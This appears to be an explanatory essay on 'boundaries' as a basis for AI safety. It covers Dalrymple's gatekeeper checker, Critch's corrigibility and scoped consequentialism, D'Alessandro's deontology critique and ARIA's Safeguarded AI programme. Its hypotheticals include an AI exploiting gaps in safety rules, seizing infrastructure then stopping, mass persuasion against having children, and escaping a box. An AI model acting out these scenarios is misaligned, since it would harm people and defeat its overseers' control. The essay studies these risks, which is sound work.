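An information measure does not detect this wrong. Suppose a stranger holds a plug that would connect the stray wire to the sealed device, but never plugs it in. Every history is the same as if he didn't exist, so the infiltration is 0 bits. If he connected the wire at random on one step in a million, the infiltration would be only about 0.0000005 bits.

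A defender could measure the stranger's power over the plug by intervening, just as we can detect a wire in a permanently sunny world by making it rain. If we moved the stranger's hand ourselves, the weather would reach the memory and reveal the power. But the same test would also detect this power in a technician who would lose his job if he touched the plug without the owner's permission. Similarly, anyone with a kitchen knife is physically able to pierce his neighbour's skin. The master is different because nothing stops him and nobody will hold him to account.

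Republican theorists disagree about what kind of check on power is enough to prevent domination. Some think effective rules that everybody knows must control the power, while others think the people under it must control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return them tonight, he doesn't dominate her, because he is answerable to her for how he keeps the keys.

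Bob's conduct depends a great deal on what Andrea told him, but the master's conduct also depends on the slave who has learned to please him. Measured in bits, the two dependences could be equal, so this measure can't reliably identify control. The difference appears only if the person with the power changes his mind. If Bob does, Andrea can demand her keys back, but if the master does, the slave can do nothing.

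Critics reply that "non-domination" is an obscure name for being secure from interference. If they are right, what matters is the probability that the master will interfere, and the history distribution contains that probability. Pettit answers that a slave with an exceptionally kind master may be quite secure and still have a master. He wants to curb the master's power, which improving the master's character wouldn't do. The example strongly supports Pettit, because I am inclined to say that I would not trade places with the slave, however reliably kind the master was.

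Non-domination can't replace the older concern with crossings, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always by known and non-arbitrary rules. Most people would hate to live there, even though nobody has a master.

The republican view helps with the case of the child and the needle. Critics object that parents have uncontrolled power over their children, yet the relationship is usually a good one. But parents' power need not be uncontrolled, since a doctor can refuse their requests, a teacher can notice bruises, and a court can remove the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination also notes that domination comes in degrees. So one can accept that parents cross a small child's boundary many times a day over her objections, and worry far more about parents who move the family to a remote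 farm and cut off contact with outsiders, because fewer people can then check their power.

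## Could a ban on boundary violations make AI systems safe?

The hard cases about violations, such as the fetus, the vaccination and the small drink, have little bearing on whether humanity survives. In 2022 Dalrymple proposed using boundaries for the narrower purpose of ensuring that survival. A rule against violating them might be imprecise in borderline cases and still exclude the ways a powerful AI system could wipe people out.

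### Safety without all of human values

Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he called his central assumption the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means having to do with duties). It holds that there is a set of features of possible futures, each a number that is never above zero, for which three things are true:

- People can understand the features.
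- We can be reasonably confident that if all of them stay near zero, *existential safety* is very likely, meaning that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its future.
- Technology within reach of present science could very probably keep them at zero.

Dalrymple compares this to protecting your hearing. You don't have to understand music to know that your ears are safe if it stays below 80 decibels.

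Features that are too weak are easy to find. For example, a feature that is 0 while humans exist and −1 once they don't is simple to understand, but an AI system could hold it at 0 by keeping a few hundred people alive in cages. A full list of what people value would rule out the cages, but nobody has such a list. Dalrymple hoped for a feature stronger than "don't kill everyone" and weaker than all the principles humanity would endorse after ideal reflection. Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries made him optimistic that one exists.

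Boundary violations fit the format, since one could give each person a feature equal to the negative of the infiltration across their boundary, which would be 0 for a perfect boundary. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple explains that he wants the measure, whatever it is, to express injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

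### One plan, from model to verdict

The *Open Agency Architecture* was Dalrymple's design for a system that would use such features. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler recommends "open agencies" over a single opaque agent. An open agency combines human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out tasks. In Dalrymple's version, some AI services write a model of the world, others help people state what they want in the model's language, and another searches for plans. A checker tests each plan against the model, and the people's representatives then decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to go ahead with it.

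A sample of the kind of rule a checker could apply comes from Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*:

P(the plan harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI did nothing) < 1/10,000.

The sample doesn't define "harm", but it could mean a boundary violation.

Suppose an AI system proposes to stop a malaria outbreak by spraying insecticide over a valley where 1,000 people live. The checker needs a model of the wind, the insecticide and the people. Nobody knows exactly how the wind behaves there, so the modellers keep every version of the model they consider plausible. The model must also specify which of its variables represent people and where each person's boundary lies. If the model leaves out the shepherds who sleep in the hills, no later step will protect them.

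The checker then compares two futures under each version of the wind, one with the spraying and one without, to find the probability that someone breathes in a poisonous dose only if the spraying goes ahead. That probability is 1 in 50,000 with a calm wind and 1 in 2,000 with the gustiest plausible wind. The limit has to hold for every version of the wind, so the checker rejects the plan. The planner then proposes spraying only at dawn when a gauge shows little wind. This lowers the worst-case probability to 1 in 20,000, and the checker accepts the new plan.

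A powerful AI system would search for a proof that the plan stays within the limit, and a small program that people can verify would check the proof. People would not have to trust the AI system, but they would still have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit it.

Read literally, the sample rule always permits doing nothing, however many people die of malaria, because nobody can be both harmed and unharmed in the same future. If malaria counts as harm, the rule also permits a plan to poison anyone who would have caught it anyway, because those people aren't counted. Measuring how badly each person fares, as the 2022 features do, would fix the second problem but not the first.

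### Violence, cancer and clean air

Dalrymple expected that a system built on boundaries could stop people dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. Unlike a bullet or a virus, which comes from outside, a tumour grows inside the boundary, so an AI system that went in to remove it would be crossing the boundary it was supposed to protect. The distinction is less clear for cancers caused by asbestos or a virus, because the cause enters from outside even though the disease develops inside.

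A ban on the AI system's own violations would also not be enough to prevent a pandemic. If a terrorist releases a virus, an AI system that does nothing has violated nobody's boundary. Dalrymple's 2022 proposal therefore has two stages. For an initial period, while the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions count. After that, violations count no matter who commits them. The first stage resembles Nozick's side constraints, and the second is closer to the "utilitarianism of rights" that he rejected.

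A ban on boundary violations would need separate clauses to protect clean air and water. An AI system that diverted a river to cool its computers could leave a town to die of thirst without touching anyone. Polluted air enters the body through the lungs, so, like the dinner guests' carbon dioxide, it need not count as infiltration. In the dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple agreed that a short list of such additions would probably be necessary. He also wanted everyone to have a minimum of good things, such as enough resources to live at least as well as before.

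### An electrician with a limited job

Critch had other uses for boundaries in mind. He restated a series of known AI safety problems in terms of them.

One is *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to cooperate when its makers want to correct it. Critch says that the system must let people reach into its workings to stop an action, rewrite its code or shut it down. It must also let them decide freely whether to intervene, without interfering with what they perceive or think. Corrigibility therefore requires a system to open its own boundary to people as well as respect theirs.

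A ban that protected every agent's boundary would forbid permanently shutting down an AI system, because shutdown ends the system's decision rule and is therefore a violation on Critch's test. To allow shutdown, the ban would have to leave AI systems unprotected, at least against their makers. But a thief could rewrite a system that opened its boundary to everybody. Critch says that a solution would prescribe how and when the system should open its boundary, but he doesn't supply that prescription.

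Critch also treats a change in someone's preferences as the opening of a boundary. Rules such as Bayes' theorem describe how beliefs should change with evidence, but preferences have no accepted equivalent. People pick up tastes and moral judgements from those around them, and Critch doesn't want to prevent this altogether because he thinks it helps them cooperate. His measure gives little guidance on which changes to prevent. Even if a chatbot talks a lonely teenager out of wanting friends, the measure doesn't rise, because persuasion adds no infiltration.

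Boundaries might also help an AI system judge when it has done enough or too much. "Enough" would usually mean enough to keep some living or life-supporting system going, such as enough food for a person or enough repairs to keep a road safe. "Too much" would often mean damaging another system's boundary, for example by moving money out of a company without permission. This definition of "too much" covers many harmful side effects, but not all. A cleaning robot that smashes a vase hasn't damaged a living system, unless we extend the owner's boundary to include her property.

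Critch's most practical suggestion is *scoped consequentialism*. Such an agent has both a goal and a scope, which limits what it may use, affect or even think about in pursuing the goal. In his example, you let an electrician into your home to repair the wiring, but she may not sneak in later to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. She also may not make your thermostat send emails from your account, because although the thermostat is electrical, sending emails has nothing to do with repairing it.

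Critch thinks it would be a mistake to include the scope in the goal as a penalty. If the electrician loses 10 points for entering without permission but gains 12 for preventing a fault, she will break in. A sufficiently valuable repair would outweigh even a larger penalty. A strict scope avoids this problem but can be too narrow. If she smells gas while fixing a socket, you would want her to tell you, even though gas isn't part of her job.

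He recommends the same approach for keeping an AI system in a box, cut off from the world except for a few output channels. The box should limit the flow of information directly, instead of relying on the system to have learned that people would prefer it to stay inside. The theory suits this case because the box's builder knows where its walls are.

### What a finite rule leaves out

Suppose an AI system takes over farming, power and transport, waits until nobody else knows how to run them, and then stops. Billions of people starve, but the system hasn't crossed anyone's boundary. One critic of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis used this case to argue that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety.

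Dalrymple could answer that the clause on resources forbids the system from stopping. Whether the 2024 sample rule also forbids this depends on when the comparison starts. Stopping harms billions of people compared with a world where the system never took over the farms. But if the comparison starts on the day the system stops, stopping counts as doing nothing and passes with a score of 0. Anyone using such a rule would have to keep the earlier starting point for as long as people depended on the system.

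Dalrymple cites the law as evidence that finite rules can work in general. He thinks increasingly formal definitions of what is definitely bad have greatly reduced bad things overall, and that the rule needs to prevent only some of the most important ones. But courts can fill gaps in the law after someone exploits them, while humanity may not get a second chance if an AI system exploits a gap in the rule. A commenter on his proposal also observes that a system that could find a suitable plan would put adversarial pressure on the theorem meant to make the plan safe. A planner rewarded for good results will tend to find the gaps in a rule even if it isn't aiming to harm anyone.

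A system that strictly protected boundaries would also block help that people want, such as surgery, so it would have to recognise valid permission. It might also have to violate one person's boundary to defend others, for example by breaking down a garage door to stop someone making a plague inside.

The most basic difficulty is finding the humans in the AI system's world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs that combine a world model with a safety specification and aim for a high-assurance guarantee. According to *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an overview of this research, these designs depend on solving the problem of ontology, which here means matching human concepts to the elements of the model. An AI system might predict what happens in the valley well using a model made of molecules, with no variable labelled "shepherd".

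Dalrymple's main answer is to have people build the model's concepts together with AI helpers, so that the model includes humans from the start. He also considers building the concept of a boundary into the modelling language itself, which might make the system more likely to represent people. The first approach seems safer, since programs that search for boundaries have so far worked only in simulations. But it requires people to understand a model detailed enough to predict the effects of a very capable system. Dalrymple's separate *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* is that this is feasible. He thinks that if either hypothesis is false, people would find out before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible if the model is obviously inadequate, but less plausible if its only flaw is that it leaves out some people.

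He preferred to specify the AI system's own Cartesian boundary by hand, which avoids the problem of embedded agency for that system. He expected a theory that places the agent inside its world to be harder to compute and to fail conservative safety requirements. His choice is reasonable because engineers know which computers run the program, but they have no such specification for the people it might harm.

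### Can an AI system follow moral rules and still be dangerous?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that giving an AI system plausible moral rules may not make it safe. Many philosophers hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Everyone who is born will suffer some harm, so on this view it is wrong to create a person if the benefits of an ordinary life don't greatly exceed the harms. The surest way to avoid that wrong would then be for there to be no more people.

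A human philosopher who reached this conclusion would probably doubt the argument, but D'Alessandro worries that an AI system might act on the conclusion. If the system expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new lives, it might disable those people first, or persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should stop having children.

D'Alessandro points out that rules about boundaries are closer to the libertarian tradition that includes Nozick. He thinks libertarian theories may avoid part of the problem, because creating someone doesn't obviously violate that person's rights. But they have trouble ruling out a monopolist buying up a scarce vital resource, or a hobbyist engineering deadly viruses at home. He doubts that they offer a simple route to safety.

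His persuasion example is also a problem for the deontic sufficiency hypothesis if boundary violations are the only features. Suppose a very persuasive AI system convinces everybody, through their eyes and ears, to have no children. Every feature could stay at 0 until the last person died of old age, and it would stay at 0 afterwards because an empty world contains no violations. The rule would need another clause, either about persuasion or about the survival of humanity.

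The rest of the argument applies less to Dalrymple's design, because his checker only accepts or rejects plans and has no moral convictions to act on. But a system that had to minimise violations by everyone, as in his second stage, would have a goal in the world and could pursue it in unwelcome ways.

D'Alessandro also considers adding strict safety rules to the system's other goals as a remedy. A ban on any act that might cause serious harm would forbid nearly everything. A limit on the probability of harm allows the system to act, but any limit is arbitrary, and small risks accumulate. If the system carried out 10,000 independent plans, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone, the chance of harming at least one person would be about 63%. A limit also gives no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would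 kill everybody. Dalrymple's checker can usually reject both and leave things as they are, but that doesn't help once the AI system runs the power grid and switching it off is itself dangerous.

### From workshops to firewalls

In February 2024, thirteen people, including Dalrymple, Critch, Garrabrant and Demski, met for three days at the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop. Lakin, who helped run it, lists the Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson and the Long Term Future Fund as its supporters. The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme gave $40,000 for further work. Most of this paid for the five-day mathematical workshop that April, and Lakin gave about $10,000 of the rest to three researchers.

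Much more money went to Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple directed at ARIA, a British government research agency. It began in 2024 and has a budget of £59 million. It originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper", a descendant of the checker in the Open Agency Architecture, could make AI systems safe enough to run things like electricity grids. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade the world to use the most capable AI systems only behind such gatekeepers.

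In 2022 Dalrymple described a related but more political idea, a "night-watchman" AI that would guarantee basic security and do nothing else. Its score would be that of the worst-off citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in access to natural resources. This would stop it from sacrificing one person for small benefits to many. But if one citizen scored −5 whatever the AI did, it could let everyone else fall from 0 to −4 without lowering its score.

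Eric Neyman independently made a similar proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). His night watchman, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Lakin commented that the proposal was related to the work on boundaries.

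Neyman assumes that people already know how to build an AI system they can trust, so his proposal covers what to do with a safe system, not how to make one. The boundaries it protects would also come from a treaty. He accepts that the great powers might insist on an exception for Taiwan, which no measurement of information would produce. One commenter asks what countries would fall back on in negotiations if war were impossible. On Earth the answer might be existing property rights, but nobody has settled who owns what in space. Others object that a single system with a monopoly on force could be corrupted and would be hard to remove. Neyman suggests a procedure for changing or retiring it with the agreement of the major powers.

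ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less point in paying a team to develop specialised ones for the gatekeeper. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

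Under the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), £18 million moves from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which will end in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that carries a proof of its own correctness. The thesis keeps the idea of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but it doesn't mention Markov blankets, infiltration or any other way of measuring a person's boundary.

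No deployed AI system is publicly known to use such a measure to decide what it may do. When ARIA changed course, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between critical systems, such as power grids. A firewall is also a boundary, but its designers know from the start which side is inside.
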